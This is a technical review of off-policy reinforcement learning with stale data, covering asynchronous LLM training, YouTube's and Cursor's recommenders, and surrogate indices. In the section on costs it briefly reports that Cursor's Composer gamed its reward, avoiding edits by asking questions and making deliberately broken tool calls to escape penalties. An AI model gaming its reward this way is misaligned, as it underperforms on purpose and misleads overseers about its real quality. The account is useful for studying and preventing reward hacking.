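Every run was stable when S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and every run collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Song's group concludes that the largest stable learning rate falls roughly as 1/S, so if the machines get new parameters half as often, each update has to be about half as large. This makes sense because the optimizer scales updates so that their size depends mainly on the learning rate, and the number and size of the updates limit how far apart the policies can get.

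The exact power of 1/S is less certain. With extra runs on the larger model, the highest stable rate lies between 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for S = 8, and between 0.8 and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for S = 32. These ranges fit any power from about 0.5 to 1.3.

Among the runs that collapsed, the product of the learning rate and the number of updates before collapse was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, whatever the synchronization interval S. This agreement is less precise than it looks, because the group recorded collapse only at each new synchronized version, so with S = 32 the collapse times had to be multiples of 32 updates. Most settings also had only one run, although three repetitions with the larger model at S = 32 gave the same collapse times.

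A lower learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, and the reward may rise for hundreds of updates before the collapse. Song and colleagues recommend a coarse search over both settings, followed by a test as long as the intended training run. At S = 32, the larger model remained stable for about 1,400 updates with a learning rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, but collapsed after 320 with 1 × 10⁻⁷.

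The product that predicts the time of collapse doesn't transfer between models. It was twice as large for Qwen3-8B, which the group trained on other problems. Yang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and sent out new parameters every eight steps. Ordinary GRPO also collapsed, but only after more than 400 steps, so the product was more than six times as large as for Qwen3-8B.

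### Tighter limits for the most outdated tokens

Yang's group compared sending new parameters after every step (a lag of 1) with sending them after every eight steps (a lag of 8). Their model was a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. The generating and training programs may choose different subnetworks for the same token, which adds to the numerical discrepancy. Routing replay prevents this by making the training program reuse the generating program's choices.

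The group's own method, SAT, narrows PPO's clipping limits for the tenth of tokens in each batch with the largest absolute log weights. It lowers the upper limit for tokens with weights above 1 and raises the lower limit for tokens with weights below 1. For example, a token with a weight above 1 and a log weight twice the cutoff for the top tenth gets an upper limit of 1.04 instead of 1.2.

| Method | AIME 2024 score, lag 1 | AIME 2024 score, lag 8 |
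|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.25 | 30.17 |
| GSPO | 32.25 | 31.46 |
| GSPO, capped weights | 32.88 | 31.21 |
| DPPO | 33.96 | 32.71 |
| GSPO, routing replay | 34.00 | 33.13 |
| GSPO, routing replay, SAT | 35.83 | 34.79 |

The scores are the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts per problem, and the untrained model scored 9.38. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so the table doesn't show the main harm from lag, which is a later collapse in performance. GRPO and GSPO without further protection collapsed this way at a lag of 8. In one run, the success rate fell from about 34% to 14%. A team that tests checkpoints often enough can keep the best one, but it loses the computing time spent after that.

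The test has only 30 problems, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence for ranking the methods. But eleven of the thirteen methods scored lower at a lag of 8, which suggests that the lag slightly lowers scores even before collapse. Routing replay alone didn't solve the problem. With GRPO, it nearly halved the average mismatch between the programs at a lag of 1, but at a lag of 8 the final mismatch was twice as large as without replay.

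These methods change how much each token counts, but the advantage may be outdated too. Suppose the old policy solved a problem in 8 of 16 attempts, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1. If the current policy would solve it in 14 of 16, the advantage of a correct answer should be 0.38.

Systems that use an outcome model have the same difficulty. *COPC* (2026) weights the outcome model's errors with clipped importance weights, much as V-trace does, and reports better results than competing methods at a lag of 64. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains that such corrections are difficult for long answers because a correction covering only a few tokens never reaches the reward at the end, while the product of the weights drifts exponentially if the correction covers every token. *BRACE* applies weights to a limited stretch of tokens and then adds the observed later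 rewards with a constant weight. Training remained stable at a lag of 50 updates, although those later rewards still reflect the old policy.

### Stale answers come from harder problems

At Meituan, 58.9% of fresh answers were correct, compared with 55.6% of answers one version old. Hu and colleagues argue that problem difficulty, not lag, causes this gap. Harder problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the policy changes. The median length was 1,015 tokens for fresh answers and 1,495 for those one version old.

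To test this, they sorted the records by difficulty. Each record contained 16 answers to one problem, and they measured difficulty by the share of correct answers. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Correct answers in the record | Success, fresh | Success, one version old | Share of fresh records | Share of older records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 10.93% | 11.27% | 19.5% | 21.3% |
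| 25–50% | 34.42% | 34.39% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| 50–75% | 60.67% | 60.05% | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Over 75% | 86.55% | 86.55% | 46.0% | 40.3% |

Within each group the gap is close to zero, which Hu and colleagues take as confirmation that lag did no harm. But they grouped the records by the same success rate they then compared. If lag had reduced a record from 13 correct answers to 11, the record would have moved from the top group to the next one, and the group averages would hardly have changed. In a second comparison, fresh and older answers in the lowest group both had a success rate of exactly 6.25%. That is one correct answer in 16, the only nonzero rate possible for a record in this group. A proper test would measure each problem's difficulty separately, for example with a fixed model before training.

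Their explanation is still probably right. The success rate on fresh data rose by 0.113 percentage points per step, so a policy one version older should score only about 0.1 points lower, which is far too little to explain a 3.3-point gap. The difference in length also fits the selection effect well.

Even correct answers from older checkpoints might slow learning, because they can produce poor updates for a policy that has since changed. In Meituan's experiments, training with a maximum lag of one or three versions stayed close to synchronous training over 100 steps, but progress was somewhat slower with three. Li and colleagues also found that higher limits on lag slowed early learning, most clearly at eight updates, the highest limit they tested.

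The selection effect matters most for a team that discards old answers, because this removes a larger share of the hard problems than of the easy ones and leaves an easier training set. GRPO also provides no training signal from a problem whose answers are all right or all wrong. In Meituan's data, rewards varied most for problems that the model solved about half the time, and the answers to these were longer and older than those to the easiest problems.

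Li's group therefore discards answers only when too many complete ones are waiting, and ranks them by

waiting lag + F × generation lag

where F is between 0 and 1. It is small if the policy's probabilities for the text already written have changed less than usual. An answer with a waiting lag of 1, a generation lag of 6 and an F of 0.1 scores 1.6. Another that waited for four updates after a quick start scores 4, so the system would discard this one first, although its total lag is smaller. Compared with asynchronous training that discarded nothing, the method raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 18.7% for the same training time.

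### Whether the results conflict

*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) is more optimistic about old answers. Its two main observations, as summarized in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), are that ordinary clipping suppresses too many tokens when answers are old, and that training without any trust region first improves and then collapses. *Prosperity before Collapse* proposes a remedy called M2PO, which masks the tokens with the most extreme weights until a measure of the spread in the batch falls below a limit.

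*Stable Asynchrony* tested M2PO at lags of 10 and 12, and training was unstable. At times, M2PO masked almost every token, and accuracy fell sharply. This is weak evidence against the original claim because the test conditions differed. The original M2PO experiments apparently used answers of one fixed age, while *Stable Asynchrony* mixed answers of different ages, some containing tokens from several model versions, which probably spreads the weights more widely. It also used the GPUs with the larger numerical discrepancies. In another setup, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found M2PO a strong competitor on old data, 1.4 points behind its own method, which bases each token's weight on the text before it.

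The other results look contradictory only if we compare the lags as plain numbers:

| Source | Lag or update interval | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stable Asynchrony* | Lag up to 10 updates | Answer weights capped at 8 | Collapse |
| *Stable Asynchrony* | Lag up to 128 updates | VCPO | Stable |
| Song and colleagues | New parameters every 8 updates, rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ | GRPO clipping | Collapse after 32 updates |
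| Song and colleagues | New parameters every 32 updates, rate 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | GRPO clipping | Stable for about 1,400 updates |
| Yang and colleagues | New parameters every 8 steps | GRPO clipping | Collapse after more than 400 steps |
| Hu and colleagues | Lag up to 3 versions | GRPO-style clipping | No collapse in 100 steps |

Hu's group made 16 updates per version, so their limit of three versions can span 48 updates, far more than the lag of ten at which *Stable Asynchrony* reported a collapse. The two studies also used different models, batch sizes and corrections, and 100 steps may be too few to reveal a late collapse.

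Meituan has used DORA as its default asynchronous system since 2025, including for a model with about 500 billion parameters. The company reports that training is two to four times as fast as before, with no loss of quality. Its engineers set the maximum lag by hand and suggest an automatic limit as a possible improvement.

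## YouTube and Cursor: correcting old user data or replacing it

A team can replace outdated records by generating new ones when a program grades a language model's answers, but when the reward depends on what users do, every new record requires showing something to a real person. YouTube trained a recommender on logs from several earlier recommenders and corrected for the differences between them and the new one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, instead releases new versions of its models every few hours, so almost all of its training data come from the current version.

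### YouTube's logs and the shortened weight

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy that picks candidates from millions of videos for YouTube's homepage and the panel beside each video. Other systems also propose candidates, and a separate model ranks them all. A recommendation earns zero unless the user clicks it, in which case the system adds up the rewards from the next 4 to 10 hours. New events reach training within 24 hours.

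Even these recent records are off-policy, because the team collected data every few hours and updated the model many times before releasing a new version. The log also included recommendations from other systems with very different policies. Methods such as PPO deal with off-policy data by keeping each new policy close to the old one until fresh data arrive. Chen's group considered that unsuitable for YouTube because the policy has to keep up with quickly changing videos and tastes, and feedback on millions of videos accumulates slowly.

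The training method, REINFORCE, makes each recorded action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. For a record from an old policy, the exact importance weight has three factors:

[d_π(xₜ) / d_π₀(xₜ)] × [π(aₜ | xₜ) / π₀(aₜ | xₜ)] × [the same ratio for every later action, multiplied together]

The first factor is the state-visitation ratio introduced earlier. Chen and colleagues keep only the middle factor and call the result a first-order approximation. It avoids the exponential growth in variance that made the sepsis records hard to use, but it adds bias. If a video earned a high reward only because the old recommender followed it with other good videos, the new policy gets the same reward signal even if it would follow that video with bad ones. The bias is small as long as the two policies give similar probabilities.

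### Estimating a mixture of old policies

Chen's team couldn't log the propensities at YouTube because it didn't control many of the systems that filled the log. Some of those systems were also deterministic, so their recorded propensities would all have been 0 or 1.

The team instead trained a network to predict which video the mixture of old systems would show. The network shares its description of the user with the main policy but has its own output layer. It learns from every logged recommendation, including the ignored ones, whereas the main policy learns only from those with a reward. Training this output layer can't alter the shared description. Two fully separate networks took more computing time and gave no better results.

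Treating deterministic systems as a random mixture makes sense if they show different videos in the same situation. Suppose one system handles three quarters of the traffic and always shows video A in some situation, and another handles the rest and always shows B. The estimated propensities are 0.75 and 0.25, the same as the pooled probabilities in the balanced estimator for several loggers.

### Recommending several videos at once

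The standard correction trains a policy to find the single best video, but YouTube shows a page of them. Chen and colleagues therefore model a page as K independent draws from the policy, with duplicates removed. A video with probability π per draw appears on the page with probability

α = 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ

Replacing π by α in the training objective multiplies the usual update by the derivative of α:

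K × (1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

The production system used K = 16, which gives these values:

| Probability per draw | Probability of appearing on the page | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 1% | 15% | 13.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 |
| 17% | 95% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 0.08 |

A good video that the policy rarely picks gets a push almost 16 times as strong. Once the video is nearly certain to appear, the push fades and other videos can gain probability. The derivation assumes that a user engages with at most one video per page and that a video's value doesn't depend on the others shown. The second assumption fails when two videos are nearly identical, because showing both adds little over showing one.

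The remaining weights can still be very large, so the team tried to control the variance by capping the weights at e³ (about 20), normalizing them within each batch, and penalizing policies that move far from the logging policy. Capping helped most in live tests, and the other two methods brought no further improvement.

### Two simulations

In the first simulation there are ten items, and item i earns a reward of i. The old policy chooses low-reward items more often, picking item i with probability (11 − i)/55, and earns 4 on average. Without a correction, the learner learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward times its old probability. It chooses items 5 and 6 14% of the time each and the best item 5% of the time, for an average reward of 5.5. With the correction, it learns to choose item 10 and earns 10.

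The second simulation has one item worth 10, one worth 9 and eight worth 1, and the system shows two at a time. The old policy chose uniformly. The standard correction puts almost all probability on the best item, while the top-K correction keeps a substantial share on the second-best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) estimates that share at about 0.4 from the published plot. The probabilities that maximize the objective are 0.53 for the best item and 0.47 for the second-best. They give an average total value of 14.3 per page, compared with 10 for a policy that draws the best item twice.

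### What changed for YouTube's users

The live experiments date from 2018 or earlier and don't describe YouTube's present system. The main measure was the time users spent watching videos.

| Tested version | Compared with | Change in watch time |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness in what users see | No randomness | Not significant |
| Trained partly on data from randomized pages | Trained without such data | +0.07% |
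| Standard correction | No correction | Not significant |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Standard correction | +0.85% |
| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | −0.35% |
| K = 8 | K = 16 | +0.15% |
| Weights capped at e⁵ (about 148) | Capped at e³ (about 20) | −0.52% |

By itself, the standard correction for the old policies had a modest benefit. It nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the old model's top recommendations, and users viewed 0.53% more videos, but they didn't watch for significantly longer. The top-K version, which builds on this correction, raised watch time but reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. Most of the measured gain in watch time therefore came from optimizing for a whole page.

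The percentages are small partly because this policy was only one of many sources of candidates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that they also can't be added up, because each improved version became the control for the next test. Only a small share of users saw the test version, so its training data came almost entirely from the control version. After a full release, the log fills with the new policy's own choices, so less correction is needed than during the test.

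The exploration test is the closest YouTube came to Cursor's approach. The team gave 5% of users a randomized policy and trained it on records from those users and from the 90% who saw the ordinary policy. They trained a comparison model on the same amount of data without the randomization. The gain of 0.07% was statistically significant, and the randomness itself did not measurably reduce watch time. Because fully random recommendations could have been inappropriate, the team always showed some of the most probable videos and drew the rest from a shortlist.

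### Later tests of the correction

*Δ-OPE* (2024) cites later work by Chen's group on user response models and an off-policy actor-critic. *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021), by other researchers, tested the original correction on public data from an online shop. The correction didn't improve an ordinary ranking score. On a score that gives rarely seen items more weight, it helped predict clicks but not purchases, which were much rarer and so suffered more from the variance of the weights. A team that cares about a rare outcome can expect less from the correction than YouTube got with its frequent ones.

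Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, questioned YouTube's decision to keep only one factor. They trained a music recommender on a public dataset of five billion interactions and multiplied the ratios of up to 15 consecutive recommendations. A doubly robust estimate put the policy's value per session at 0.613 without correction, 0.625 with one factor, 0.631 with ten and 0.630 with fifteen. Most of the gain therefore came from the single factor. The differences among the corrected versions are tiny, and the results have no error ranges.

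The best cap on the weights was 0.5. The new policy started as a copy of the estimated old one, so every weight was 1 at first and the cap reduced them all equally. The correction changed a record's relative influence only when the new policy became less than half as likely as the old one to produce that sequence. It therefore reduced the influence of records the new policy had moved away from, but never gave extra influence to rare ones.

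These results rest on offline estimates that disagree. Logged sessions had an average reward of 0.59. With plain importance weighting, the new policies' estimated reward was between 1.3 and 1.5, more than twice that average, while the outcome model's estimate was about 0.53. Matveev and colleagues attribute the disagreement to capped weights and errors in the estimated propensities. When rewards are never negative, capping can only lower an estimate, so the propensities are the more likely cause. They acknowledge that offline evaluation can't fully replace a live test.

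The Chinese video platform Kuaishou did run a live test, and it compares old data with new more directly than anything from YouTube. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that by then served 25% of the traffic. One group of users got a version trained only on records from the older recommendation pipeline. Another got a version whose training data also included the new recommender's own records, with about the same total. The changes are relative to the previous version of the recommender, on the main Kuaishou app:

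| Measure | Older pipeline's records only | Including the new recommender's records |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Watch time | +1.05% | +0.65% |
| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% |

Newer records improved every measure here except watch time, and the platform's second app showed the same pattern for these five measures. But the test doesn't fairly compare correcting old data with collecting new data, because Kuaishou never corrected the old data. It couldn't obtain the older pipeline's propensities, and instead of estimating them as YouTube did, it used the new model's own probabilities, which makes the importance weight 1. The test shows that uncorrected old data are worse than a mixture of old and new data, but not how much of the gap a correction would have closed.

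*Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on logs followed by reinforcement learning has since become common in recommenders that generate their suggestions token by token. These models often pass a hundred to more than a thousand candidates to a ranking model. Researchers seldom measure the effect of reinforcement learning on lists that long, although YouTube's results for different values of K suggest that list length matters.

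### Cursor's release cycle

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 the feature handled over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, a suggestion earns

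0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the best policy makes a suggestion exactly when p is above 25%.

According to Jain, Cursor replaces old data because the standard training formula requires actions drawn from the policy being trained. After one update, all existing records come from the previous policy. Importance weights can correct for this, as YouTube's system shows, but Cursor instead released the updated model and collected new data. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor receives about 33 million in two hours.

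Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and users benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions.

Fresh data can still have gaps. When Tab shows no suggestion, the log doesn't show whether the user would have accepted one. If a version stops making suggestions in some kind of file, even its newest logs will lack this information for those files. As with any missing overlap, the policy has to keep showing suggestions there occasionally.

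*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. If the new version passes automated tests for regressions, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

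Jackson and colleagues say that this kind of training is noisy and needs large batches even with fresh data. Old data would make it harder still, and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. That agrees with the collapses seen in language models trained on outdated answers. Composer also writes its answers token by token, so an exact correction would multiply far more ratios per record than one for YouTube's single recommendation.

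Cursor reports the following A/B results for Composer 1.5. They are company figures, published without sample sizes or error ranges:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

Cursor's results support the loop as a whole, including its reward and tests, but Cursor published no comparison with a version trained on corrected older data. YouTube never tested a model trained only on its fresh records. So neither company's experiments show that its choice was better than the other's.

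### How an outcome's delay becomes policy lag

Cursor's method works because users respond quickly. Let d be the delay between an action and its outcome, and T the time between releases. The number of releases during the delay is either the whole number just below d/T or the one just above it, depending on when in the cycle the action took place. If actions are spread evenly over the cycle, the average is exactly d/T:

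policy lag ≈ outcome delay / release interval

Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so with releases every five hours the lag averages at most 0.2 versions, and at least four outcomes in five arrive while the version that produced them is still in use. An outcome measured after a week, such as whether the code is still there, arrives about 34 versions later. A 30-day outcome arrives 144 versions later.

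| Outcome delay | Release every 2 hours | Every 5 hours | Every day | Every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 10 hours | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 1 week | 84 | 34 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 30 days | 360 | 144 | 30 | 2.1 |
| 60 days | 720 | 288 | 60 | 4.3 |

The last entry is the online shop, whose 60-day outcomes lagged by four versions. If finished records wait for a batch to fill, that wait adds to d.

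How much a lag of 144 versions matters depends on how far the policy moved over those releases. Suppose each release shifts the policy slightly, in the way the reserve prices at Bing shifted, and one release reduces the effective sample size for single decisions by 0.01%. If every release moves the policy in the same direction, the loss accelerates as it did at Bing, and the log keeps 89% of its effective size after 34 releases and 13% after 144. If the releases move it in unrelated directions, the loss grows only in proportion to the lag, and 99% remains after 144.

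Much more is lost with longer sequences. If each record contains ten such decisions, all shifting in the same direction, 31% remains after 34 releases and about a billionth after 144. A team should therefore compute the weights for its own versions before discarding a log because of its age.

The formula also shows why releasing faster doesn't help with slow outcomes. Halving T doubles the number of versions between an action and its 30-day outcome. If each version changes half as much, the policy has moved just as far by the time the outcome arrives. Faster releases reduce that distance only when outcomes can arrive before the next update.

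### Which costs each choice carries

Correcting old records takes little user time. YouTube's extra output layer required computing power but no additional recommendations, and the same log could be reused for several candidate policies. However, the dropped factors and the cap introduce bias, the weights add variance, and the correction depends on estimated propensities. It also can't evaluate a video that none of the old systems showed.

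Collecting new data avoids most of these problems, but it requires a lot of traffic and a fast route from users' actions to a released model. A product with a thousandth of Tab's traffic would collect 33,000 records in two hours instead of 33 million. It would need almost three months to match Tab's batch, and if it released a new model during that time, the earlier records would be outdated.

Collecting new data from each version also exposes users to that version after only brief testing. Cursor runs automated tests for regressions before a release, but some faults appear only in use. At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed through monitoring and changed the reward. YouTube could be more cautious by trying a new policy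 on a small share of users while the established policy supplied the training data.

Cursor also originally dropped records in which Composer called a tool, such as a file reader, incorrectly. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and training made such calls more common. Cursor solved this by keeping the records as negative examples. The problem arose even with on-policy data because whether Cursor dropped a record depended on Composer's action.

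The difference between the two companies' approaches may not last as coding agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours or less often, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, since users would judge a finished result. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, the data would lag by 1.6 versions if a user returned after eight hours and by 12 after a 60-hour weekend. Each record would also contain more decisions, so more weights would be multiplied together as the lag grew.

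In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, a model trained for long-running tasks, as The Indian Express reported in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor explains that a single reward at the end of a long run is a noisy signal of where the run went wrong, so it added short written hints at the point of a mistake and trained the model to act as it would have with the hint. This makes training less dependent on the final outcome, but it requires recognizing mistakes when they happen. It still takes a week to learn whether a user is satisfied a week later. To use that outcome, a company with a five-hour cycle would have to store the probabilities of its models' actions now, even if its current training doesn't need them.

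## Outcomes that arrive after the policy and the users have changed

A music-streaming service may want to know whether a new recommender will keep its listeners for a year. By the time year-long outcomes are known for listeners who used the old recommender, the service has probably replaced it several times, and listeners' tastes may have changed too. In *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024) combine complete old records with early signals such as clicks and likes. They build on an older idea from medicine and economics, predicting the late outcome from early ones.

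### Predicting the late outcome

Suppose the online shop also records whether a customer clicks a link in the email within a week. In the old records, 80% of the customers who clicked ordered again within 60 days, compared with 40% of the others. Half of the customers click after offer B and a quarter after offer A, which gives the usual return rates of 60% and 50%. The shop now runs version 5 for a week, and 47.5% of its customers click. The predicted return rate is

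0.475 × 0.8 + 0.525 × 0.4 = 0.59

This is the correct value, 53 days early and without any importance weights.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give this kind of prediction its name. A surrogate index is the expected late outcome, given a person's early outcomes and earlier characteristics. One dataset, with both early and late outcomes, supplies the prediction. An experiment supplies the early outcomes under the new treatment. Apart from a fair assignment of people to treatments, the method needs two assumptions:

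- Surrogacy: the early outcomes carry the whole effect. Among similar customers with the same early outcomes, knowing who got which offer doesn't help to predict who will return.
- Comparability: the link between early and late outcomes is the same in both datasets.

A new policy can break surrogacy by raising the early outcome without raising the late one. If a sensational subject line for offer B raises clicks from 50% to 70%, but the extra clicks come from people who are only curious, the index rises to 68% while the return rate stays at 60%. Athey's group gives a similar example with clickbait advertisements and suggests adding a second early outcome, such as time spent on the website. The risk is greater if the shop trains a policy to maximize the index, because training then favors actions that raise the index even when they don't raise the return rate.

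A new policy can break comparability by attracting different customers. Suppose version 5 brings in people who click as often as the old customers but buy less, and the log doesn't record what distinguishes them. If only 60% of the people who click return, the true return rate is 49.5%, but the index still gives 59%.

When the link changes for everyone in an experiment, a comparison of two versions suffers less than the value of either. Under surrogacy, the bias formula of Athey and colleagues reduces to

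error in the difference = Σₛ (old link − current link) × (change in the share of people with early outcome s)

where the link is the average late outcome of people with early outcome s. Version 5 raises clicks by 20 percentage points over version 1. If the return rate after a click is 60% instead of 80% under both versions, the index overstates the difference by 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 points. If all return rates fall by the same amount, the error is zero.

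### The job-training test

Athey's group tested the index on a Californian program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, and the data cover 36 quarters for each group. Over those nine years, the program raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

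The researchers then hid the later Riverside outcomes. They fitted the index on 13,725 people from three other places, without using data on who had received the program there. The early outcomes were employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares the index with the average of the program's effect on employment so far, both in percentage points.

| Quarters of early outcomes | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
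|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and the effect was large at first and then faded. The simple average therefore overstated the long-run effect for years. The index used data from the other places to estimate how far early employment predicts later employment, and after six quarters it was close to the true long-run effect. For earnings, the six-quarter index estimated a gain of $239 per quarter, compared with a true gain of $249.

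The first six quarters are a sixth of the 36 quarters being averaged, which makes the task somewhat easier. A team without the later data also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough but three weren't. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a shared library of indices that have already matched long-run results.

The hidden data also allowed tests of both assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy passed because, among people with the same six quarters of early outcomes, program participants had a long-run employment rate only 0.4 percentage points above the control group's, well within the margin of error. Comparability failed because the employment rate in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than elsewhere among people with the same early outcomes, a difference of about three standard errors. If that gap was similar for everyone, it mostly cancelled out when the two Riverside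 groups were compared, which would explain why the index still came so close.

Without the assumptions, the six-quarter data barely narrow down the effect. It could be anywhere from −7.6 to 19.4 points if comparability can fail in any way, and anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4 points if surrogacy can.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalyses the same program with ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients of the many early outcomes. Its index came closer to the true effect with 32 quarters of outcomes than with 16, and closer still when it used earnings and welfare payments as well as employment. Extrapolating the average effect of the first 32 quarters still gave an estimate outside the 95% confidence interval of the long-run effect.

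### Weighting the early outcomes

Importance weighting of old, complete records doesn't need surrogacy, but it is noisy and ignores the early outcomes. Saito and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method they call LOPE. It divides the expected late outcome into a part that the early outcomes explain and a part that still depends on the action. For the first part, it weights each record by its early outcomes s instead of its action:

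w(x, s) = π(s | x) / π₀(s | x)

This weight is the probability of those early outcomes under the target policy divided by their probability under the old policy. In the shop, 27.5% of customers click under version 1 and 47.5% under version 5, so a customer who clicked gets a weight of 1.73 and any other customer gets 0.72. The mean squared weight falls from 8.11 to 1.20, which raises the effective sample size of 1,000 old records from 123 to 833.

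The shop can compute these weights without running version 5. Each weight is the average of the ordinary action weights over the actions that could have led to the same early outcome. Under version 1, 18% of clicks follow offer B, which has a weight of 9, and the rest follow offer A, which has a weight of 0.11, so the average weight for a click is 1.73. In practice, a classifier predicts the action from the situation and the early outcomes. Records from a short trial of the new policy can improve the classifier but aren't required.

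The second part uses an outcome model ĥ(x, a, s), in a form similar to the doubly robust estimator:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [w(xᵢ, sᵢ) × (rᵢ − ĥ(xᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ)) + ĥ(xᵢ, π)]

where ĥ(xᵢ, π) is the average prediction under the target policy. Suppose the offers don't affect clicks at all, but B still brings back 60% of customers and A 50%. All the early-outcome weights are then 1, and weighting alone returns version 1's value of 0.51. If the model predicts 40% for B and 30% for A, both predictions are 20 points too low, but their difference is right. The estimate is then (0.51 − 0.31) + 0.39 = 0.59, as it should be.

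So the model only has to get the differences between actions right among people with the same early outcomes. Surrogacy alone isn't enough to make the estimate unbiased, although Saito and colleagues state that it is, whatever the model predicts. Their proof requires the model's error to be the same for every action, and surrogacy doesn't ensure that. In the original example, where the action affects the final outcome only through clicks, a model that overestimates B by ten points raises the estimate from 0.59 to about 0.67.

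Adding more early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible, but it also makes it easier to tell which action a person received. If the early outcomes reveal the action completely, the new weights equal the old ones and the gain in precision disappears.

### Three weeks on a streaming service

The researchers, most of whom worked at Spotify, tested LOPE on a music-streaming platform. In May 2023, about four million users got one of three recommendation policies for three weeks. A baseline policy, choosing among more than a thousand recommendations, had earlier produced a log of several million records. The early outcomes were streams, clicks, likes and dislikes on day 7, and the late outcome was streams on day 21. The table gives the mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, measured against the results of the full experiment.

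| Method | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 8.47 | 9.74 | 6.61 |
| Surrogate index | 8.32 | 9.57 | 6.48 |
| Doubly robust | 8.05 | 9.41 | 6.34 |
| LOPE | 7.00 | 8.62 | 5.72 |

LOPE had the lowest error for all three policies. Its mean squared error was 8% to 13% lower than that of the doubly robust estimator, the next best. The paper reports 9% to 15% because it divides the difference by LOPE's error rather than the doubly robust estimator's. LOPE's root mean squared error, which reflects the typical size of an error, was only 4% to 7% lower. The paper gives no error ranges for these results.

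The advantage was larger in simulations, where the researchers controlled how badly surrogacy failed. With 1,000 records and a moderate violation, LOPE's mean squared error was 71% lower than that of the surrogate index. The surrogate index stayed biased no matter how much data it had. When late outcomes were very noisy, LOPE's error was 45% lower than the doubly robust estimator's but about the same as the surrogate index's. There, LOPE picked the better of two policies about 85% of the time, compared with 79% for the weighting methods.

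A 21-day outcome is also much easier to predict than whether a listener stays for a year. Saito and colleagues say a test with longer-term outcomes would be valuable. They add that their method, like the others in the table, assumes early and late outcomes behave the same way in the old log and the new experiment, although listeners may want different songs in different seasons.

### Why weights can't repair a changed world

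Suppose an action succeeded 60% of the time last year and succeeds 40% of the time now. If the old and new policies both always choose it, every importance weight is 1, so the usual checks on effective sample size, average weight and extreme weights all pass. But the estimate from last year's records is still 60%. The weights depend only on the probabilities of actions, so they can't reveal a change in the outcomes of those actions.

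Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, distinguish changes with outside causes, such as a competitor's new offer, from changes that the system's own actions produce. If customers get tired of offer B because the shop keeps sending it, the shop has caused the change, and a policy that sends B more often will probably speed it up.

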